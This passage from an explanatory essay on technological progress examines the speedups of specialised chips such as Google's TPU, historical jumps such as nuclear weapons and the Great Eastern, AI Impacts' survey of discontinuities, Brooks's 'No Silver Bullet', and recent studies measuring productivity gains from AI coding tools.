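| Convolutional networks (often for images) | 5% | 40 and 71 times |

Weighted by use, the TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the Intel processor and 15 times as fast as a GPU of the same period. The Intel comparison is somewhat generous to the TPU because the Intel processor used floating-point arithmetic. An 8-bit version of one network ran about 3.5 times faster on the Intel processor, and if all six networks gained as much, the TPU's average lead over it would fall to about eight times. That is still a big gap, since Jouppi and colleagues note that tenfold differences between commercial products are rare in this field.

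SPECint was then growing 12 per cent a year. At that rate, a 29-fold gain amounts to 30 years of progress, and an eightfold gain to 18. AI Impacts would call either a moderate jump. But the relevant trend is the speed of neural networks, which GPUs were already raising quickly, so the true jump was probably smaller. Nvidia's P40 GPU, released too late for the comparison, had a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's.

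Google gave up a lot of flexibility for the speed. The first TPU could run neural networks but not train them, and it relied on an ordinary processor to send it instructions. With 16-bit numbers it worked at a quarter of its full speed. It did not speed up spreadsheets or payroll programs, and even among neural networks the gains were uneven. The LSTM that ran only 1.2 times faster spent 62 per cent of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and a simulation suggested that a clock four times as fast would give networks of this kind almost no speedup. Moving a network to the TPU was fairly easy if it was written in Google's TensorFlow software, but only because Google had already written the compiler and drivers.

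### One matrix multiplication, 62,806 times faster

Programmers can also specialise by fitting a program to a chip they already have. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, started with a four-line Python program that multiplied two matrices, or tables of numbers. Rewriting it in C made it 47 times faster, and further tuning brought the total speedup to 62,806 times, according to Mytton, in *Paper notes*. One of Leiserson's co-authors, Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, broke down a similar experiment step by step, using matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

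| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 times |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 times |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 times |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3 times |
| Work divided among cores | 3.0 | 18 times |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.3 | 2.3 times |
| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9 times |
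| Programmer chooses vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8 times |

Together, these changes make the program 53,292 times faster. Unlike the improvements to algorithms, which reduced the amount of arithmetic, they removed waste. Every version still does about 69 billion multiplications. Python, for instance, works out each number's type every time it uses the number, while a C compiler does this before the program starts. The order of the loops matters because a processor fetches memory in blocks of eight neighbouring numbers, and a loop that jumps from row to row uses one of the eight and discards the rest. A vector instruction does the same operation on several numbers at once.

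The final version ran at 42 per cent of the machine's theoretical peak, so further tuning on the same machine could have made it at most 2.4 times faster. The starting point was also unusually bad. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) describes Python as completely unsuited to the task and warns that the task should give very exaggerated results.

The speedup took programming effort, and some of that effort applied to only one kind of machine. When Schardl moved the 0.39-second program to a newer machine with 48 cores, it ran in about 0.12 seconds, reaching only a quarter of that machine's peak speed. A version rewritten by hand for the new machine took 0.052 seconds and beat Intel's library for such work, though Intel's library was faster when only 24 cores were in use.

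Other programmers don't have to repeat the work, though. Intel's library took 0.41 seconds on the original machine, almost the same as the hand-tuned program, and any programmer can call it with a line or two of code. A library like this can speed up any program that multiplies matrices, but not one that sorts names.

Similar waste exists in much other software. An MIT CSAIL article, *If transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, gives the example of a programmer who needs to recognise a spoken "yes" or "no" and adapts a program that recognises a wide range of words. If each such shortcut is 80 per cent as efficient as a custom solution, a program that stacks twenty of them runs at about 1 per cent of its possible speed. Removing this waste is unlikely to bring a large general gain, because it differs from program to program and somebody has to find and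 remove it each time. Leiserson and colleagues expect the gains from such work to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

### Does specialisation slow general progress?

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that specialisation leaves users who can't specialise worse off. Chip design and factories have large fixed costs, which makers spread over all the chips they sell. For decades, faster processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. When progress slows, people replace their computers less often, and users whose work suits specialised chips switch to them. That leaves less money for improving general-purpose processors, so progress slows further and more users leave.

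Whether a specialised chip is worth making also depends on how fast general-purpose chips improve. Jouppi and colleagues mention a 1995 speech recognition system that ran neural networks 25 times faster than a contemporary workstation. Workstations improving by 52 per cent a year would close that gap in under eight years, but at 4 per cent a year they would take 82 years.

According to Thompson's slides, when general-purpose processors were gaining 48 per cent a year in performance per dollar, a specialised chip that was 100 times faster had to sell about 83,000 copies to be worthwhile. When those gains are 8 per cent a year, 15,000 copies are enough. For a chip that is only twice as fast, the same slowdown reduces the number from a million to 81,000.

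This explains well why users specialise once general progress has slowed, but it is harder to show that specialisation then makes the slowdown worse. Heat had stalled clock speeds by the mid-2000s, a decade before Google deployed its TPU, so heat is enough to explain the original slowdown. In Shape of Code's figures, growth fell from 13.9 per cent a year on the benchmark version dated 2007 to 10.5 per cent on the 2017 version. Either lost sales or the growing difficulty of shrinking transistors could explain that fall. Specialised chips also depend on many of the same manufacturing advances as general-purpose ones, so buyers who switch may still be helping to pay for those advances.

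### How general AI chips have become

The strongest objection to treating AI chips as narrow is that neural networks have many uses. Jouppi and colleagues made this point about the first TPU, which was used for speech recognition, translation, image recognition and search ranking. Later TPUs could train networks as well as run them. Matrix multiplication also has uses outside AI, including weather prediction, video compression, molecular modelling and game engines, according to C++Now's *MatMul Part1* (2025).

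Chips have improved much faster at this operation than at general-purpose computing. The same slides give about 1.6 trillion operations a second for each GPU that trained AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and 125 trillion for each GPU that trained the language model GPT-3 in 2020. That is nearly 80 times as many, although part of the gain comes from replacing 32-bit numbers with 16-bit ones. At Shape of Code's rates, an average desktop would have become about 2.6 times faster in those eight years.

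Makers of general-purpose processors have responded by adding matrix units to their own chips. *Ozaki Scheme II Is Fast on CPUs Too* (2026) measured an Intel Xeon server processor at 51.6 trillion operations a second when multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers, and 2.3 trillion with the 64-bit numbers common in scientific work. A single instruction to its matrix unit does 16,384 multiplications and additions. The paper's method uses these units for very precise arithmetic that normally needs slow software, building each result from many 8-bit multiplications. The extra multiplications use up part of the 8-bit speed advantage, but the method lets scientists use hardware that became common because of AI.

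AI chips are now a fairly general tool, though partly because people have changed the work to suit the chips. A company that once wrote different programs for translation and speech recognition can now train a neural network for each, and a faster matrix unit speeds up both. Work that nobody has managed to recast this way gains much less. A database query, for example, typically does little arithmetic on each item it fetches and spends much of its time waiting for memory.

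## Explosives and other sudden jumps in the history of technology

Processors became far better at nearly everything, but gradually. Explosives barely improved for a thousand years until 1945, when nuclear weapons made them more than two thousand times as powerful for their weight. This is probably the most famous jump in the history of technology, and it is useful to study because researchers have assessed it on several measures and got very different answers.

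### Energy per kilogram

The usual measure of an explosive is its relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the factor for chemical explosives at about 0.5 a thousand years ago and about 2 just before the atomic bomb. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki, had a factor of about 4,500. It weighed under five tonnes and exploded with the force of some 20,000 tonnes of TNT.

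On those round figures, the factor had been doubling roughly every 500 years, and the bomb added eleven doublings at once, or about 5,500 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years, assuming exponential growth since gunpowder. Assuming linear growth instead, or leaving out gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years. The comparison slightly understates the jump because the bomb's weight includes its casing and machinery, while the chemical explosives' weights don't.

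The jump seems to have happened because chemical explosives rearrange the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release energy from inside the nucleus. According to Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, nuclear energy is typically about a hundred thousand times greater than chemical energy for the same mass. Even the poorest nuclear store holds about a thousand times more than the richest chemical one, and nothing lies between them, so gradual improvements in chemical explosives could not have led to the bomb.

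Engineers also couldn't build a weak, cheap bomb first, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of fuel, known as the critical mass. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who made the guess about jumps in algorithms, points out in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that making early nuclear weapons weaker or less reliable couldn't really make them cheaper. Most new technologies start out worse than the old ones in several ways and overtake them gradually, but the bomb could start out worse only by being more expensive.

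### Cost and destruction

It was certainly expensive. AI Impacts estimated what the same amount of explosive energy cost from different sources, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, with a share of development costs | $111,000 |
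| US plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

These numbers are unreliable. The $16,800 comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before take-off, what the bomb cost, and the pilot answered about $25 million. The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the material, while the nuclear figures cover much more of the weapon, so chemical bombs cost more than the table implies. Still, it is hard to find a large improvement in these figures. The first atomic bombs seem to have delivered energy at roughly the price of TNT, or at a much higher price if the cost of inventing them is included.

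The two results are consistent because energy per dollar is energy per kilogram divided by cost per kilogram. Fat Man released about 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, but by AI Impacts' estimate it cost about 7,000 times as much per kilogram. A bomber crew got the full benefit of the higher energy per kilogram because their plane could carry only a limited weight, but on those figures the government that paid for the bomb got less energy per dollar than TNT would have provided.

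Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considers two theories that might explain why the first atomic bombs were about as cost-effective as chemical explosives. In the first, every possible project gets a little cheaper each year and people start each one as soon as it is worth its price, so no project suddenly becomes a bargain. But a few years before 1945 even most physicists thought nuclear weapons were impossible, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. Grace finds some support for the second theory, that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find many small ones. That might explain why chemical explosives were already fairly cheap, but not why the first atomic bombs cost about the same, and I see little reason to rule out coincidence.

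Destruction is a broader measure than energy. On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 American bombers dropped some 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo. The fires burned about 16 square miles of the city and killed perhaps 100,000 people. Five months later, a single bomber dropped a bomb on Hiroshima with the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The bomb destroyed between four and five square miles and killed roughly as many people. Hiroshima was a much smaller city, so there was less to burn, but by this measure the atomic raid was no great advance on the worst raid with ordinary bombs.

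However, the atomic bomb destroyed about 80 times the area per bomber. This matters for cost because planes and crews appear to have been much more expensive than the bombs they carried. Grace generally expects progress to look smoother on measures closer to what people want. She concedes that nuclear weapons may be an exception, because the full cost of bombing a city may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

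Christiano made a rough estimate of that fuller cost. He assumes that firebombing cost about $10,000 per death and that each nuclear weapon would kill about 100,000 people. Developing the bomb cost about $2 billion at the prices of the time. Spread over the two bombs dropped on Japan, that is also about $10,000 per death. By 1950 the United States had more than 100 bombs. Spread over 100 bombs, development comes to $20 million each, and building each one cost about $25 million more, for a total of $450 per death. Christiano puts the advantage by then at roughly tenfold.

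He offers these numbers tentatively, and they assume that every bomb would reach a crowded city. Several people who replied to him doubted this, because the bombers were slow and the Soviet Union was acquiring jet fighters. One said that the United States had barely a dozen bombs in 1948, most of them unusable. If the estimate is even roughly right, the broader measure also improved very fast. Christiano notes that the economy was doubling about every 20 years, and at that pace a tenfold gain takes 66 years. But this gain came from several years of manufacturing after the first test, limited mainly by the production of fissile material.

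Energy per dollar also improved. The 2013 plan's $400 a ton is about a fortieth of the cost per ton of building one more bomb in 1946. This figure is very approximate, because some of the weapons in the plan may be refurbished old ones and designers deliberately made at least one of them less powerful than it could have been. A fortyfold gain over 67 years averages less than 6 per cent a year.

### A survey of 38 trends

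AI Impacts studied nuclear weapons as part of a survey of sudden progress, meant to inform forecasts about AI. The survey covers 38 trends, though Grace also gives the number as 37. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, many from questions posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They then looked for measures that each technology might have affected, and dropped many suggestions because they found no data.

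They usually extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, and found 63 events that came at least ten years early on some measure. For 48 of these, the earlier trend was too short or noisy to show a clear departure. Of the other 15, ten were worth more than a century of earlier progress and five were worth between ten and a hundred years.

The table lists the ten jumps, with sizes from AI Impacts. The last column is a judgement of how fully each measure captures what people wanted from the technology, since AI Impacts didn't grade the measures by breadth.

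| Event | Measure | Size of jump (years) | Breadth of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Narrow: one dimension of a monument |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Middling: many uses, but short messages on one route |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Narrow: ignores speed and profit |
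| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Same as the first | 1,335 | Middling |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 | Very narrow: height was a by-product |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Middling: many kinds of journey, but ignores cost and capacity |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | Narrow: one dimension of a bridge |
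| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 | Narrow: ignores cost |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Narrow: one military use |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 | Narrow: one property of a material |

AI Impacts separately lists five smaller jumps of much the same kind: the size of the warship HMS *Warrior* in 1860, the height of the Eiffel Tower in 1889, the speed of the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft in 1956, the altitude of some pellets shot into space in 1957, and the height of the Burj Khalifa in 2009.

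None of the fifteen jumps was in anything as broad as the cost of transport or the output of an economy. Several hardly improved what their owners cared about. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, sending its shells 25 miles up, but the shells carried a small payload, and the gun often needed a new barrel and could only hit a target the size of a city.

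The telegraph is the strongest candidate for a broad jump, because so much trade and diplomacy depended on news from overseas. But the first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed after about a month. Engineers use a broader measure of communication, which multiplies the information a link can carry per second by the distance it covers. On that measure, AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate between 1840 and 2015. The telegraph, like nuclear weapons, therefore jumped on one measure while progressing smoothly on another.

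### How gradual progress can produce a jump

Some of the jumps came from technologies that had been improving steadily before they could compete for the record. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But a non-stop crossing takes a range of about 1,600 miles, and early planes could fly only hundreds of feet. Planes kept getting faster as their range increased. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the best liner. That single jump in the record included sixteen years of gains in aeroplane speed.

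Missiles are a purer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is moving when it starts to coast. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, Grace calculates that crossing the Atlantic requires about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft that could carry a weapon across was far slower, so the first missile to make the crossing had to break the speed record for doing so by a huge margin, however gradually rockets had improved. Someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

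A broad trend can change abruptly even when the narrow trends within it are smooth. A record such as the fastest ocean crossing by any means reflects the best of several technologies rather than their average, so its rate of improvement can change abruptly when a smoothly improving new technology overtakes the old leader. Averaging does smooth measures such as total output or the average cost of a journey, because a new technology affects them only in proportion to its use. One aeroplane carrying two men, for example, barely changes the average crossing. Grace raises the question of how specific and general trends compare but leaves it open.

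### Which kinds of measure jump

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how close they came to the purpose of the technology. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is desirable but far from the whole purpose. A performance measure, such as cotton cleaned per person per day, comes close to the purpose, and a value measure also accounts for costs. Of 16 trends in product features, 11 contained at least one jump of a century or more, including those where the earlier trend was unclear. So did three of the eight trends in technical features, such as the brightness of lamps, but none of the six trends in product performance.

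These results fit the expected pattern but are weak evidence for it. The sample had only six trends, and if a third of all performance trends contained a large jump, a sample of that size would miss them all about 9 per cent of the time. None of the value measures jumped, but there were only three, and they were the hardest to find data for.

The distinction between features and performance is also different from the one between narrow and general. Cotton cleaned per person per day measures how well a cotton gin does its job, but that job is a single task. The survey contains few broad measures, and the closest are probably in medicine and printing. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because it replaced a treatment that was about as effective, though much more unpleasant. The printing press caused no clear jump in the number of books, but the time book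 production took to double fell from 104 years to 43.

Faster growth often accompanied the jumps. By Grace's quick count, the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Other jumps were followed by long periods without progress. Nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years. Across all the trends, large and clear jumps accounted for an average of about 14 per cent of total progress.

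### Selection and the choice of trend

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress. The researchers looked where people suspected a jump, so this share is not an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Even that bound is uncertain, because the researchers examined only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps. Grace expects many small errors in the data, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten large events.

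Ships are the clearest example of how much the size of a jump can depend on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares the *Great Eastern* with the largest Royal Navy ships because it lacks a long record of ships in general. If the earlier growth was exponential, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight.

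But the navy's ships had been growing faster than an exponential. The tonnage figures fit a hyperbola, a curve on which growth keeps speeding up until the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. One over the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869. On this curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 years ahead in tonnage and 13 years ahead in weight. The navy's own ships had 11 jumps in tonnage on the usual assumption, but none of ten years or more on this curve.

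The hyperbola makes a large jump impossible, though. It predicts infinitely large ships by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be much more than 11 years early. The curve fits the past well, but its forecast is absurd, and a shipbuilder of the time would have had little reason to rely on it. The size of the jump also depends on which dimension is measured. *Discontinuous Progress*, a separate study by Nuño Sempere, finds a jump of about 40 years in length, since the ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors. Doubling every dimension of a ship multiplies its volume by eight, so a jump in length will look smaller than the same jump in volume.

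We can also check the size of the jump without a curve, by seeing how long other builders took to catch up with the *Great Eastern*. They built a longer ship in 1899, one of greater gross tonnage in 1901 and one that could carry more passengers in 1913. The *Great Eastern* was therefore about 40 to 55 years early. That is a real jump, but much smaller than 400 years, and it may partly reflect low demand for such a ship.

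### A base rate from 50 technologies

Sempere later tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list not made with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's coverage of the history of technology, read about each and judged whether it had ever advanced suddenly. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called the jumps big in 12 technologies, or 24 per cent of the list, including aviation, printing, radar, transistors and nuclear weapons.

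Sempere made these judgements after brief reading, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him too ready to see them. He guessed that a third of his 12 technologies would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That gives four technologies in 50, or 8 per cent, which he rounded to about 10 per cent. For a technology that does have a jump, he put the chance of it happening in any given year at about 1 per cent.

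A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two percentages measure different things. Sempere estimated how many technologies look like strong candidates for a jump, while the 32 per cent was closer to the share of strong candidates that pass the test. The team had already investigated eight of Sempere's technologies. He rated seven of them as big jumps, and the team found large, clear jumps in three. Three-sevenths of 24 per cent is about 10 per cent, close to Sempere's guess, although the sample is tiny.

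The reply also raised the problem of what counts as one technology. Sempere's list includes both robotics and condoms, and a field as wide as robotics contains many separate technologies, any one of which might jump. If that explained his results, wide fields should have had more big jumps. Sempere sorted the fields by his own sense of their width and found big jumps in 24 per cent of both the wide and the narrow ones. Medium-sized jumps were more common in wide fields, at 29 per cent compared with 10 per cent in narrow ones. This test doesn't measure how broad the gains were, because a sudden advance in one part of a wide field would count as a jump for the whole field.

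Another critic thought the exercise close to useless, because anyone who searches enough archives can find some measure on which a development was gradual. Specialists may have watched a number rise slowly for years, but the critic cared more about whether the effects were sudden for everyone else. European ships may have grown gradually and still shocked the Aztecs. The objection is fair when researchers pick the smooth measure after the event. It is weaker for a measure such as cost, which buyers care about in advance. The early atomic bombs made explosive energy no cheaper, yet they still shocked the rest of the world.

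## Software development: the search for a tenfold gain in productivity

Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, thought that managers were hoping for a "silver bullet" that would make software costs fall as fast as hardware costs. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) argued that no single development in technology or management promised by itself even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. This was a forecast, whereas researchers measured the jumps in explosives and ship sizes long after they happened.

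Brooks expected steady work on many smaller innovations to add up to a tenfold gain, but he didn't expect any single innovation to produce one. He also thought people were judging software unfairly by comparing it with computer hardware, which had improved faster than any other technology.

### Essence and accident

Brooks divides the difficulties of making software into two kinds. Essential difficulties come from the problem itself. A payroll program must handle every tax rule, pension scheme and type of contract, whatever language the programmer writes it in. Accidental difficulties, meaning incidental ones rather than mishaps, come from the tools of the day, such as a slow computer or an awkward programming language.

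Brooks gives four reasons why the essential part of software development is hard. Programmers turn any repeated part of a program into a single subroutine, so a bigger program has more different parts, and these interact. Software also has to fit arbitrary rules that many other people and institutions made. Successful programs keep changing because users find new purposes for them. And it's hard to draw a program the way an architect draws a building.

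In his view, the great advances of the past had removed accidental difficulties. High-level languages let programmers stop thinking about the registers and channels of a particular machine, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Time-sharing let programmers see results before they forgot what they were doing. That benefit ends once the computer responds in about a tenth of a second, because people don't notice any further improvement.

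The forecast applies Amdahl's law to human effort. Even a perfect tool that eliminated all the accidental work could bring a tenfold gain only if that work took up at least nine-tenths of the effort. By the same arithmetic, high-level languages could have brought a fivefold gain only if at least four-fifths of the earlier work was accidental. Brooks believed that by 1986 conceptual work already took most of the time, and that thinking would still be the main activity of a programmer's day even with a computer ten times faster.

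The arithmetic is sound, but Brooks estimated the shares from experience rather than measuring them, and his limit applies only to tools that don't help with the essential work. He considered artificial intelligence, which in 1986 largely meant expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. He thought these could usefully pass on the best programmers' habits to everyone else, but he expected no tenfold gain because the hard part of building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it". His argument doesn't cover an AI system that helps decide what to say, and today's systems do some design and testing as well as writing code.

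### Objections and Brooks's reply

Brad Cox, who helped create the programming language Objective-C, says in a preface to an online copy of Brooks's essay that he disagreed with it strongly enough to write a book and found a company. He thought that programmers should assemble software from interchangeable parts made by others, as manufacturers do, but that they lacked a proper market for the parts.

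Brooks had already accepted much of this. He called buying software instead of building it the most radical solution, and pointed out that using *n* copies of a program in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by *n*. By that measure, selling a program to ten customers instead of one is already a tenfold gain. But sharing a program helps only people with similar needs, and it doesn't make the next new program quicker to write.

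David Harel, another computer scientist, imagined in 1992 that the same essay had come out in 1952, when its forecast would have been badly wrong. Brooks answered him and other critics in a chapter he added to his book *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1995. He said that accidental difficulties had dominated programming in the 1950s, so his reasoning would have led to a different forecast then. He added that the accidental share was a question of fact, and that none of his critics had put it as high as nine-tenths. This is a good reply to anyone proposing a better language or editor, but a weaker one to Cox, because reusing software also avoids repeating the essential work.

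### A company that tried to double its output

AI coding tools are the most serious candidate for a silver bullet since Brooks wrote. The first widely used ones, in 2022, completed lines of code as a programmer typed. Later ones, called agents, can carry out whole tasks.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within twelve months. The officer chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to review, and merging it adds the changes to the main code. The company put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools. It gave the researchers, none of whom worked there, records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

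Output did double, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. The comparison covered the 564 developers with at least three active months. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted AI and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

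The true effect could be smaller or larger. The simplest method put the average effect of adoption at 42 per cent, while two stricter methods gave 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. The stricter methods probably understate a gain that grows over time. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive people may use them more.

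The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, so programmers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects that the company had started since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

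Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, which is some evidence that quality held up, but that measure wouldn't detect code that works now and is hard to maintain later.

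### From lines of code to finished software

A pull request is an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the gain into later stages of development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study compared developers who adopted AI with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

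| Measure of output | Multiple of the level expected without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI increased lines of code well over tenfold but increased releases, the versions that developers package for people to use, by less than a third. Some of the 17-fold gain in lines of code probably wasn't real, since an AI tool can write fifty lines where ten would do. Releases are an imperfect measure too, because a release with twice as many new features still counts as one. But these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole drop in the gains, which continues through all six rows.

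Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. Either the extra apps weren't much good or people hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

Their explanation is a model in which each stage of production combines the work arriving from the previous stage with human effort. How far a gain passes through depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one ingredient can make up for less of the other. They estimate σ at 0.25. That is low, and it means that a flood of code does little for a team with no time to review it. If the arriving work became unlimited and human effort at the next stage stayed the same, the most that stage's output could rise is

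maximum gain = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which output initially rises when the arriving work rises by 1 per cent. With σ at 0.25, the exponent is −1/3. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code raises output by just 26 per cent, and a tenfold gain would require θ to be 0.999. The real limit should be looser, because programmers who save time on writing can spend it on reviewing. The model leaves that out, which its authors call a significant simplification.

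Private companies show a similar gap. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Adopting agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. These averages include employees who hardly used the tools, so it isn't surprising that they are lower than the GitHub figures. But the number of tasks that firms marked as finished in their project-tracking systems didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that firms had moved to fewer, bigger tasks.

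Here too, work piled up at review. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, and reviewers wrote 35 per cent more comments per request.

### Randomised trials and self-reports

None of these studies assigned AI to people at random. In early 2025, METR, the research organisation that estimates time horizons, ran a trial that randomly decided for each task whether developers could use AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints part of the trial's summary. Sixteen experienced developers carried out 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers knew their code very well, and the result fits the small gain that He and colleagues found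 in older projects.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and warns readers not to rely on them. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. Among the 47 new recruits, the cut was 4 per cent, and the interval again included zero.

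But developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One reported not submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If that account is right, the trial was missing the tasks with tenfold gains. METR (2026) therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low, but notes that only a minority of tasks and developers dropped out, which limits the error.

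Self-reported gains are larger. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an interactive chart that the project didn't need. The same difficulty arises with Gustafson's enlarged computing jobs.

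Even the lower figures may be too high. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who knew about that error, gave the lowest answers in the survey. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

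The same contrast between one task and overall work appears at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a speedup of about 52 times on one task involving code for training AI models. In its September 2026 system card, a document that describes a new model and its risks, the company reported no sustained doubling of its overall pace that it could attribute to AI. Both findings are self-reported, and they are compatible because training code is only one part of AI research. The second is perhaps more believable, because a company selling AI has no obvious commercial reason to understate what AI does for it.

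### Bottlenecks or slow spread

One explanation for why so much extra code has produced so little extra software is that the other stages of the work, especially review, now limit output. Another is that the gain is still spreading and companies haven't yet learned to use the tools well.

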